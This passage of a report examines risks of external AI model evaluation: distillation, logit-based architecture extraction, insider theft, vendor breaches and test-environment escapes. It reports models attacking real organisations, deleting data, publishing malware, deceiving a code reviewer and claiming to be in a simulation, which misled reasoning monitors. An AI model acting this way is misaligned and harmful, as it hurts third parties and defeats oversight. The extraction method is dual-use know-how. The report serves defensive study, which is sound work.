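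The cross-entropy loss helps explain this. It becomes very large when the student assigns almost no probability to something the teacher often writes, so the student learns to spread its probability over everything the teacher might write. It then makes more mistakes on a single attempt but can solve more problems given many attempts. Reinforcement learning afterwards makes those occasional successes more reliable. Javaheri and colleagues tested this only on mathematics, and combined the two steps only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, but large developers commonly train in the same order.

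A rival developer with thousands of chips and its own reinforcement learning could make good use of a million leaked answers from a model. A small criminal group would gain less from them than from stolen weights, which it could use as soon as it loaded them. A distilled copy also becomes outdated, and matching the original model's next version requires collecting new answers and training on them.

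### When testing looks like copying

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model carries out long computer tasks on its own. It has 2,000 tasks, runs each one 10 times because the results vary, and makes 50 calls to the model in each run:

2,000 × 10 × 50 = 1,000,000 exchanges

This legitimate and fairly ordinary test would produce more than six times the traffic that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and ten times the traffic in the attack that Google described. It would produce under a third of Moonshot's total and about a thirteenth of MiniMax's. A limit low enough to stop the DeepSeek campaign would also stop the evaluator before it finished a sixth of its runs.

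Per-account limits would work even worse. The accounts in Anthropic's February figures averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, and OpenAI's suspicious users averaged four prompts at the July peak. An evaluator with one account and a million exchanges would look far more alarming than any of them, so labs cannot distinguish testing from copying by volume alone.

The content of prompts helps only a little in telling cloning from legitimate evaluation. Anthropic looks for repetitive prompts, a narrow focus on valuable skills, and attempts to draw out the model's reasoning. But evaluators also repeat tasks to get reliable averages, concentrate on skills such as hacking, and read the reasoning to see whether a model is holding back. And they want to switch to the newest version as soon as it is available, as MiniMax apparently did.

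Signs of concealment are more useful. Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns, and the NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage. A recognised evaluator has no need to spread its requests across thousands of accounts to hide them. It can tell the developer in advance who will run which tests, how often and for how long, and the developer can then ask about any departure from the plan.

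But a plan cannot show what happens to the answers afterwards. The million exchanges in the example make up 20,000 complete records of a model at work, and the evaluator knows which runs succeeded because it scores every one. Together, the records are close to a ready-made training set, with about a billion tokens if each reply has 1,000. For a known evaluator, the more important safeguards are probably those that govern where the records are stored, who can read them and when the evaluator deletes them.

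None of the published accusations described here involves an external evaluator's account. The nearest connection is impersonation. Anthropic lists security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up schemes among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. The lack of a known case involving an evaluator is only mildly reassuring, because evaluators hold very few accounts compared with the tens of thousands in these campaigns, so there would be few cases to find even if they misused their access fairly often.

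### Altering the answers

Developers can resist distillation by making a model's answers worse training material. The US agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected copiers. Jiang tested nine ways of doing this, which reworded the answers, replaced some with wrong ones or left something out. The table gives the strongest version of each type. The second column is the altered teacher's score, which reflects the performance an ordinary user or an evaluator would get.

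| Change to the answers | Teacher's maths score | Student's maths score | Student's coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 68% | 92% |
| Heavy rewording | 72% | 69% | 90% |
| 30% replaced with wrong answers | 60% | 67% | 94% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 68% | 64% | 93% |
| Working removed | 13% | 31% | 94% |

Removing the working from the teacher's answers was the only change that clearly hurt the student, but it also made the teacher nearly useless for mathematics. Jiang used a single pair of models from the same family, which may make copying easier. But the copier in this experiment just trained on whatever the teacher returned, and a real copier would probably try harder.

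The row with wrong answers is the most worrying for outside testing. Replacing 30% of the answers lowered the student's performance by about one percentage point and the teacher's by eighteen. If a developer's systems misclassified an evaluator as a copier and altered the answers it received without telling it, the evaluator could conclude that a dangerous model was much less capable than it is. A developer that uses this defence would need to exempt evaluators reliably and let them confirm the exemption.

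More refined alterations have not held up well either. Antidistillation sampling changes how the teacher picks its words, to harm a student more than a user. In its original evaluation, it reduced a student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Libon and colleagues retested it against copiers who had somewhat larger budgets and prepared their data more carefully, and found that the student's loss of accuracy could shrink to a few per cent. Javaheri and colleagues found that mild and moderate versions lost their effect once the student went through reinforcement learning. The strongest version still worked, but it had reduced the teacher's performance by 86%.

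Developers more commonly hide the raw reasoning and show a summary. Javaheri and colleagues tested how well this protects Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, a student model that had only the summaries and final answers to learn from did about as well as one trained on the full reasoning. The students were small and the subject was mathematics, so summaries may protect other skills better. Still, the result weakens the argument that evaluators should be refused the raw reasoning because showing customers only summaries prevents copying.

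Refusing all questions on a subject seems to work better, where that is practical. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity questions foiled one company's attempt to copy the model's hacking skills. People who evaluate a model's hacking ability need the answers that such safeguards block, so this defence also depends on the developer knowing who is asking.

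### Detecting copiers and copies

A single request rarely reveals its purpose, since a researcher and a copier might ask for the same proof. Javaheri and colleagues therefore argue for defences that examine many related requests together. They think current defences mostly detect a campaign after the fact, because copiers spread their requests over many accounts and places. OpenAI took about four weeks to shut the operation down after the first sign of activity in July. Anthropic and OpenAI share information about such campaigns with other companies, which could help when a copier uses several developers' models at once.

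A developer may also be able to find traces of its model in a rival's finished one. Rawat and colleagues take text from a possible teacher and measure how likely the suspected student finds it, compared with an earlier model from the same family as the student:

score = average of [ln *S*(*y*) − ln *R*(*y*)]

*S*(*y*) is the probability the suspected student gives each token of the teacher's text, and *R*(*y*) is the probability the earlier model gives it. If one candidate's text gains much more than the others', that candidate is probably the teacher. In one experiment, the method identified the right teacher after the student had trained on just 32 examples.

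They also tested the method on seven public models whose makers had openly distilled them from DeepSeek-R1. It chose the right teacher out of ten candidates every time. When they gave it only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, it failed every time. An independent investigator would usually have only a closed model's final answers. The developer has the full reasoning and could run the test itself, but it would then be producing the evidence for its own accusation.

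Determining whether a model was distilled at all is harder than picking its teacher from a list of candidates. In controlled tests, the method was right 83% of the time when it was calibrated on the same teacher, but only 61% of the time with an unfamiliar teacher, compared with 50% for guessing. Rawat and colleagues also found signs that DeepSeek-R1 may have learned from OpenAI's o1 or Alibaba's QwQ, but they call this preliminary. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the work.

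Account checks leave the model's output intact, which avoids the main drawback of altering its answers. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and OpenAI has strengthened its sign-up controls. These checks make slow progress against large campaigns, because new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, as Just Security reported. They work much better for evaluators, since a developer deals with a few dozen at most and can check each institution and its staff in person. The checks mainly burden independent researchers without a well-known employer, who may look the same on a sign-up form as the people who impersonate them.

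## Learning how a model was built

Someone can learn how to build a similar model without copying the original's weights or imitating its answers. The knowledge they need is the training recipe, which covers the model's architecture, training data and the developer's methods. Hurel and colleagues call this risk "capability reconstruction". Most of the recipe is in documents and people's heads, but an outsider can calculate a small part of the architecture from the model's outputs.

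### Working out a model's width from its logits

Just before a model scores the possible next tokens, it has condensed the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's width. Wider models usually have more parameters in total, so the width is a clue to a closed model's size. The model's final layer turns the hidden state into logits with one multiplication:

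*z* = *Wh*

Here *h* is the hidden state, *W* is the table of weights in the final layer, and *z* is the list of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The largest version of LLaMA had 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, so its 32,000 logits depended on only 8,192 numbers.

A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens shows how this reveals the width. Suppose three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). The model computes a token's logit by multiplying each number in the hidden state by the token's matching weight and adding the results.

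| Token | Weights | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that the third prompt's column is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, so the table of logits has rank 2. The rank can never exceed the model's width, however many prompts the outsider sends.

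A standard calculation can find such mixtures in a real model, where nobody could spot them by eye. It produces singular values, which measure how far the columns spread in each independent direction. For the toy table, these are about 13.7, 2.7 and 0. Two of them are above zero, so the width is 2. In a real model, rounding errors turn the zeros into tiny positive numbers, so the outsider looks for the point where the values drop sharply. The number of prompts must exceed the width, because each prompt produces one column and 100 columns cannot show more than 100 directions.

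In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tried the method on six open-weight models. For five of them, the estimated width was within one dimension of the published width. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively used only 757 of its dimensions.

### The attack on OpenAI's models

Commercial APIs did not return every logit. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers set a "logit bias", a number added to a token's logit to make the model choose it more or less often. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token *r*:

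*zᵢ* − *zᵣ* = *yᵢ* − *yᵣ* − *B*

*B* is the bias added to token *i*, and the *y* values are the log-probabilities that the API returns. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token's logit, so that amount cancels out. Repeating this with other tokens makes it possible to rebuild the whole list of logits.

OpenAI gave them permission to attack five models that it offered in January 2024.

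| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers extracted the full final layer only from ada and babbage, and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One suggested fix was to stop customers from combining logit bias with log-probabilities in the same request. The researchers could still recover logits without log-probabilities, but it took 3.7 queries per logit instead of a quarter of a query.

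The attack yields very little of a model. In the largest LLaMA, the final layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. The attack recovers even these weights only in scrambled form, because different weights can produce the same logits. In the toy model, doubling every weight and halving every hidden state would leave the logits unchanged. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract a second layer and no immediate practical use for the final layer alone. Theorists have since studied simpler systems. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) examines whether someone could efficiently copy a hidden Markov model, an early type of language model, through queries alone.

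Evaluators with grey-box access would not need the bias trick if the developer gave them log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary. About 9,000 prompts would then reveal a width of 8,192. But an evaluator who wants the probability of one dangerous answer needs log-probabilities only for the tokens in that answer. The attack requires at least as many logits per prompt as the model's width, so a developer can prevent it by limiting how many it returns for any one prompt. The developer could also tell a trusted evaluator the width. The risk of revealing the architecture is therefore a weak reason to refuse log-probabilities, although their value for distillation is a stronger one.

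### What documents and people carry

Logits reveal nothing about how a developer chose its data or trained the model, which are probably the more valuable parts of the recipe. Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access could help someone reconstruct a model's capabilities.

| What the evaluator can see | Risk of reconstruction |
|---|---|
| Training data and methods | High |
| Internal test results | Medium |
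| Model internals, read-only | Medium |
| Answers to queries | Low |
| Computing infrastructure | Low |

The ratings come from workshops and published research, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The order seems plausible. A rival can learn from a description of the training data which sources the developer used, in what proportions, and how experts graded the model's answers. The rival would otherwise have to find out what works through its own experiments. Test results reveal less about methods, but they show what a model can do and where its developer is heading. They reveal more when a report also explains why a score improved.

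Evaluators need some of this material. At the deepest level of access, Charnock and colleagues would share dataset breakdowns and test reports along with activations and gradients. Based on the ratings above, the breakdowns and reports could reveal more about how the model was built than the activations and gradients would.

People also carry tacit knowledge, which they pick up from experience and may never write down, and some evaluators work with competing developers. METR, for example, has examined four and has staff working inside at least two of them. An evaluator might watch one company abandon a training method after three expensive failures. If a rival later asks whether the method is worth trying, even a doubtful look could save the rival millions of dollars. Security logs would not record this leak because no file would have moved.

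A developer's secret is sometimes also a safety lesson for other developers. For example, an evaluator might discover that a particular way of rewarding a model taught it to cheat on tests. Warning other developers would make their models safer, but it would also reveal what the first developer had been trying. A rule against sharing anything learned at one company with another would prevent both the leak and the warning.

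Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators information only when they need it, keeping different kinds of information in separate systems, and adding contract terms against using the information to compete. These measures work better for documents than for what evaluators learn through experience. An evaluation organisation could also assign separate teams to competing developers, but it would then need more specialists and find it harder to compare safety practices across companies.

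### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, was charged with stealing secrets about the company's training data centres, which he could get without breaking in. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said he uploaded it to his personal Google Cloud account. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the material was chip blueprints meant to reduce Google's dependence on the chipmaker Nvidia. Prosecutors said the thefts began when a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him.

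In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called his conduct "a calculated breach of trust". In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft counts, though Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

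On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

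An evaluator would normally see less of a company than an employee like Ding, and for a shorter time. Apollo Research's team, for example, is spending four months at OpenAI, while Ding joined Google in 2019 and took documents over about 11 months. But an evaluator who is allowed to read confidential documents could misuse that access to take them, as Ding did. The judge's low opinion of the theft is not reassuring, since a more careful person could presumably take more.

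Limits on network traffic that protect a model's weights would do little to stop someone from stealing documents about how the model was built. A collection of 2,000 pages, at 500 words a page, is about 6 megabytes of plain text, less than 1% of a daily allowance of one gigabyte. Diagrams would make the files larger, but someone could still send out the whole collection within days. A developer has to control who can open each document and watch for unusual copying, though neither measure stops people from remembering what they have read.

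### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, which suffered a breach in 2026, more closely resembles an outside institution that works for several developers. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so it saw part of how each improved its models.

The attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. A group called TeamPCP put malicious code into two releases of the library. According to a LiteLLM statement reported by TechInformed, the releases appeared on 24 March, after someone compromised a maintainer's account. The code collected passwords and other credentials from computers that installed it. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with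 companies including OpenAI*).

What the attackers learned about training is much less certain. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes this as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. Most of this is Mercor's own code and people's personal data, but the article adds that the breach may also have exposed customers' criteria for selecting data, instructions for labelling it, and training strategies. Reports that customers' datasets and projects had leaked were unconfirmed, according to Nolan.

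Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, a spokesman confirmed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. But in July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor was in talks to raise money at twice its previous valuation and still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its customers. The prospect of losing business may therefore give contractors little incentive to protect their customers' secrets.

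External evaluators share two of Mercor's weaknesses. A break-in at one organisation could expose information from several developers, and someone testing several companies' models might install a tool for connecting to many AI services. An evaluator that only sends prompts would hold much less information about how a model was built than a company that makes training data. One with full dataset descriptions and internal test reports might hold more.

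The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to work with Chinese AI developers, which compete with its existing customers. A contractor can serve competitors without passing secrets between them, but each new client creates another chance for the contractor's staff to do so, even by accident. An international research body with members from competing countries would carry the same risk.

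### Using a recipe without the chips or the staff

A training recipe is much harder to use than stolen weights, because its holder still has to train a model. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on 40 experiments at $5 million each, and another $200 million on the final training run. With a perfect recipe, a rival could skip the experiments and spend $200 million instead of $400 million. The recipe would be worth little to a criminal group with $10 million, which could not afford the final run.

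The rival also needs people who can adapt the recipe. Its chips and software may differ from the original developer's, and a long training run can fail in ways the documents do not cover. Some of Ding's material would have required even more, because a chip blueprint is useful only to someone who can get the chip manufactured. These requirements may be one reason Hurel and colleagues rated infrastructure details as a low risk for reconstruction, although they used the Google case to illustrate that category.

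Leaked training data needs less adaptation. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that datasets made by experts are a large part of why models keep improving now that developers have collected most of the web. A company that already trains large models could use such a dataset almost at once, or copy the instructions that produced it. But ChinaTalk also says the American advantage in specialised data is rapidly vanishing, so any one leak may not stay valuable for long.

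Well-funded competitors and governments are therefore best placed to use a recipe. They may gain a good deal from a few sentences, because they already have the chips, the staff and most of the method. Unlike a stolen copy of one model, the knowledge can also help them build the next one. When a developer shares its recipe with an evaluator, the evaluator's other clients and its staff's next employers probably matter more than the size of the files shared.

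Knowledge of a company's practices can also help people who don't intend to train a model. In April, a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that they guessed the model's location partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. One member also worked for an Anthropic contractor, so the leaked information was only part of how they got in.

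## Misused accounts and test environments that fail

Outside access can cause harm even if nobody copies a model or learns how it was built. Someone might borrow or steal a login, or keep using one after the work it was for ends. A model can also do damage itself if an evaluator tests it in an environment with an unintended way out.

### Access that a developer can switch off

Software usually identifies itself to an API with a key, a long string of characters that it sends with every request. Requests sent with an evaluator's key look like the evaluator's own, even if they come from a colleague who borrowed the key, a thief who copied it from a laptop or a program that found it in a public file. If the account has special privileges, such as access to a helpful-only model, whoever holds the key gets those too.

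A developer can cancel a key within minutes, although it cannot recall stolen weights. Cancelling the key only prevents further use, so the user keeps every answer already received, including any working hacking tool. The developer also has to discover the misuse before it can respond.

Thieves have more time to exploit accounts that a developer forgets to close. Suppose ten evaluators get accounts for a test of 20 business days, the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose. If the developer closes the accounts after those four weeks, they are open for a total of 280 account-days. If it forgets them for a year, they are open for 3,650, thirteen times as many, and for most of that time no legitimate user is around to notice a stranger. Setting an expiry date when opening each account is an easy remedy.

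A developer can also reduce "standing access", meaning permission that someone holds all the time instead of requesting it for a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a security drive that began in April cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, but it gives no figures.

### The Mythos Preview case

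On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, which has strong hacking abilities. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group had been using the model without permission since the day of the announcement.

Anthropic confirmed only part of this. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access affected its core systems or extended beyond that vendor's environment.

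The other details come from Bloomberg. The group used a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to gather information about unreleased models. It guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, with help from the Mercor leak and the member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that they got in but weaker evidence of how they did it. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access.

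Guessing a model's address should not be enough to use it, because the server should also check that the user has permission. If Bloomberg's account is right, the vendor's environment either lacked this check or accepted a contractor's login that should have failed the check. The Next Web blamed a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of the vendor.

The reports do not identify any victims. The group said it was acting out of curiosity, and Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic was still investigating when it made its statement, so the statement does not establish how the group got in, what it asked the model to do or when it lost access.

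David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The formula for several holders of the weights supports this. If 2,000 people each have a one-in-1,000 chance per year of lending or losing a login, the chance of at least one failure is about 86%. For a team of 20 evaluators, it is about 2%. The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, but the comparison suggests that a small evaluation team adds little to the risk from a large group of early customers, unless the team's accounts have more privileges.

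### Why testers want safeguards off and the internet on

Developers protect their public models with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. These classifiers can hide what the model itself can do, so evaluators ask developers to switch some of them off.

They sometimes want internet access for a similar reason. Human attackers look things up and download tools, so a model tested without a connection may appear less dangerous than it would be in an attacker's hands. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests become unrealistic without controlled internet access.

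Each of these requests removes a layer of protection, so safety depends more on the evaluator's own network settings and staff. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the evaluator contains the test properly. A containment failure may also harm people unconnected to the developer or the evaluator.

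### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had this problem in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which models practise hacking. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts, or runs. AISI had deliberately turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and had given the models internet access so they could download tools.

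In 10 runs, models went outside the test and took actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs. The other nine runs were among Mythos 5's 43, or 21%. That percentage is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

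In the most serious action, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive the person reviewing it, who refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, though the agents had targeted real people, and GitHub, which hosted the project, had to help remove what they left behind. AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

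On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. But the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

The most important missing control was live monitoring designed for the test, which could have blocked the actions as they happened. AISI detected them only through its general security systems. It also had no fine-grained limits on what the models could access online. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and admitted that it did not reconsider quickly enough as newer models became more capable.

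The instructions were incomplete too. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. That can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went outside the test even when they had the right instructions for solving it.

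AISI could not say in August how far the models understood that their targets were real. But in October Anthropic considered the behaviour of its own model, Mythos 5, severe, according to Arghire (2026) in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' tools. AISI's detailed admissions about its own mistakes make that hard to believe.

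### Irregular's open connection

AISI had chosen to connect its test to the internet, but Irregular's test environment was connected because of a configuration error. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, so the models had some reason to treat the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and reached Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 23 and 24 July it found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations through Irregular's environment. It told Irregular and began notifying the victims on 27 July.

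The incidents involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Irregular informed OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI models had exploited a real website, and Meta had a similar case. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported in September that Google had confirmed that its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May. Anthropic's and Google's disclosures came seven weeks apart.

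The known victims include a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular usually checks such names but missed this one because the site was not widely known. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the site in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Ending the test would not restore those records or make the exposed data private again.

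In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to access more of the company's systems. An internal Anthropic research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped once it identified the target as real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed anything.

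Irregular says all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, which it traces to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. The incidents share a cause, the open connection, and better checks on fictional names would have prevented only some of the damage.

Constantin argues that a fault at one supplier is different from four companies separately losing control of their models. The disclosures are weak evidence of four independent failures, but they do show the danger of developers relying on the same evaluator, since one wrong setting exposed the public to models from four of them.

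The faulty environment does not fully excuse the models. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. It revised this view after rerunning parts of the tests with varied evidence that the targets were real. Mythos 5 often continued even as that evidence became clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

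### The October events at Trajectory Labs

Similar incidents occurred after the summer's reforms had begun. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three in October that involved the company Trajectory Labs. During an outside alignment evaluation, AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and impersonated staff. They did not access any private data.

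The agents could evidently reach the live internet, whether or not the evaluator intended it. These events occurred in an alignment test, but the rules Anthropic had introduced in August apply to cyber-related evaluations. A rule based on what an agent can reach would cover more tests than one based on the subject of the evaluation.

### How long the failures went unnoticed

The delay before discovery varied far more than the time people needed to respond.

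| Case | Misuse began | Came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April (reported) | 21 April, in the press | 2 weeks |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three Irregular incidents | April | Late July | About 3 months |
| Another Irregular incident, involving an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months |

Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because the company had overlooked a set of transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. It found them while preparing material for an independent review by METR, before the review began. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer inspection and found no further incidents of similar severity.

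Hacking tests are difficult to monitor because the model is supposed to hack. According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Suppose incidents occur in 10 out of 100,000 runs, and a monitor catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless runs. It would raise about 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

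A strict network rule avoids much of this problem. If a test needs to contact only three addresses, the system can block all others without working out what the model is trying to do. If evaluators allow wider internet access, a person or program has to judge whether each action is part of the test.

Anthropic tested several monitors on records of its incidents and found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Evaluators who read a chain of thought need to compare it with the network records and the model's actions.

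Testing schedules leave little time to check test environments. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations, which can involve thousands of simulations. An evaluator under that pressure may reuse an environment without confirming that its connections are still closed or that nobody has registered a fictional company's name.

### What developers and evaluators changed

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and had resumed them by 31 August under new conditions. It asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them:

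- The test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, and the keys stay outside the sandbox.
- The evaluator checks the isolation before every evaluation, partly by having the model look for a way out under close human supervision.
- The evaluator confirms that the task has a solution within the rules.
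- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It tells the model not to use the internet instead of asserting that there is no connection.
- A live monitor ends any run that breaks the rules and alerts a person.

A closed network would have stopped the Irregular incidents, and live monitoring might have shortened AISI's from days to minutes. Keeping the keys outside the sandbox makes it harder for a model to take and misuse the evaluator's login. Anthropic still allows internet access for some tests if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop runs that go beyond what the test allows.

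AISI is making similar changes. It is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges and live monitoring that can block actions. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and AISI is checking old evaluations for incidents it may have missed. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, supported the emphasis on live oversight and warned that detection after an incident "will not be enough", according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026).

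Irregular disabled the faulty evaluation, expanded its human review of model behaviour and set up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. It plans to recheck fictional names regularly and to publish a white paper on safe testing. It also wants evaluators and developers to agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident, so that victims don't wait for information while the two sides negotiate.

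OpenAI promised to review how it approves lowered safeguards and internet access for outside tests. The review would also cover how evaluators handle login credentials, when they must stop a test, and how they report incidents.

Anthropic and METR agreed that METR would independently investigate the four Irregular incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement gives an outside institution more access because outside testing failed, but METR can investigate without running a hacking model on an open network.

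Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, although Anthropic restricted both models to selected US organisations. The timing suggests a possible connection with the July incident, but Ticong gives no evidence of one.

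## Commercial interests and the limits on testing before release

A developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model risks its business interests as well as security. A leak or a delay mostly harms the developer, while the public shares the benefit of a good test. Developers have therefore tended to give evaluators little time and limited access.

### What a developer can lose

A developer's lead is the time before a rival can sell a model as good as its own. Suppose a lead is worth $500 million a month, and deep access for an evaluator creates a 1% chance of a leak that would shorten it by four months. The expected loss is:

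0.01 × 4 × $500 million = $20 million

The figures are invented, but they show why a small risk can matter. The developer has a 1% chance of losing $2 billion and otherwise loses nothing. No evaluator could cover a loss that large. The $71 million in commitments that METR raised in 2026 would cover less than 4% of it.

Someone who tests a model before release also learns that it exists, what it does well and roughly when it will launch. If this leaked, a rival could bring its own launch forward, and customers might put off buying the current version. Most of this information becomes public at launch, so a developer can protect it with a short period of confidentiality.

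Testing can harm a developer's reputation even when it goes as it should. Charnock and colleagues list the publication of worrying model behaviour among the risks of wider access. A true report that a model deceives its users could reduce the developer's sales, but those users have a strong interest in reading it.

Outside tests also take up staff time. Someone has to set up the accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often in the busy weeks before a launch.

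### Trade secrets and contracts

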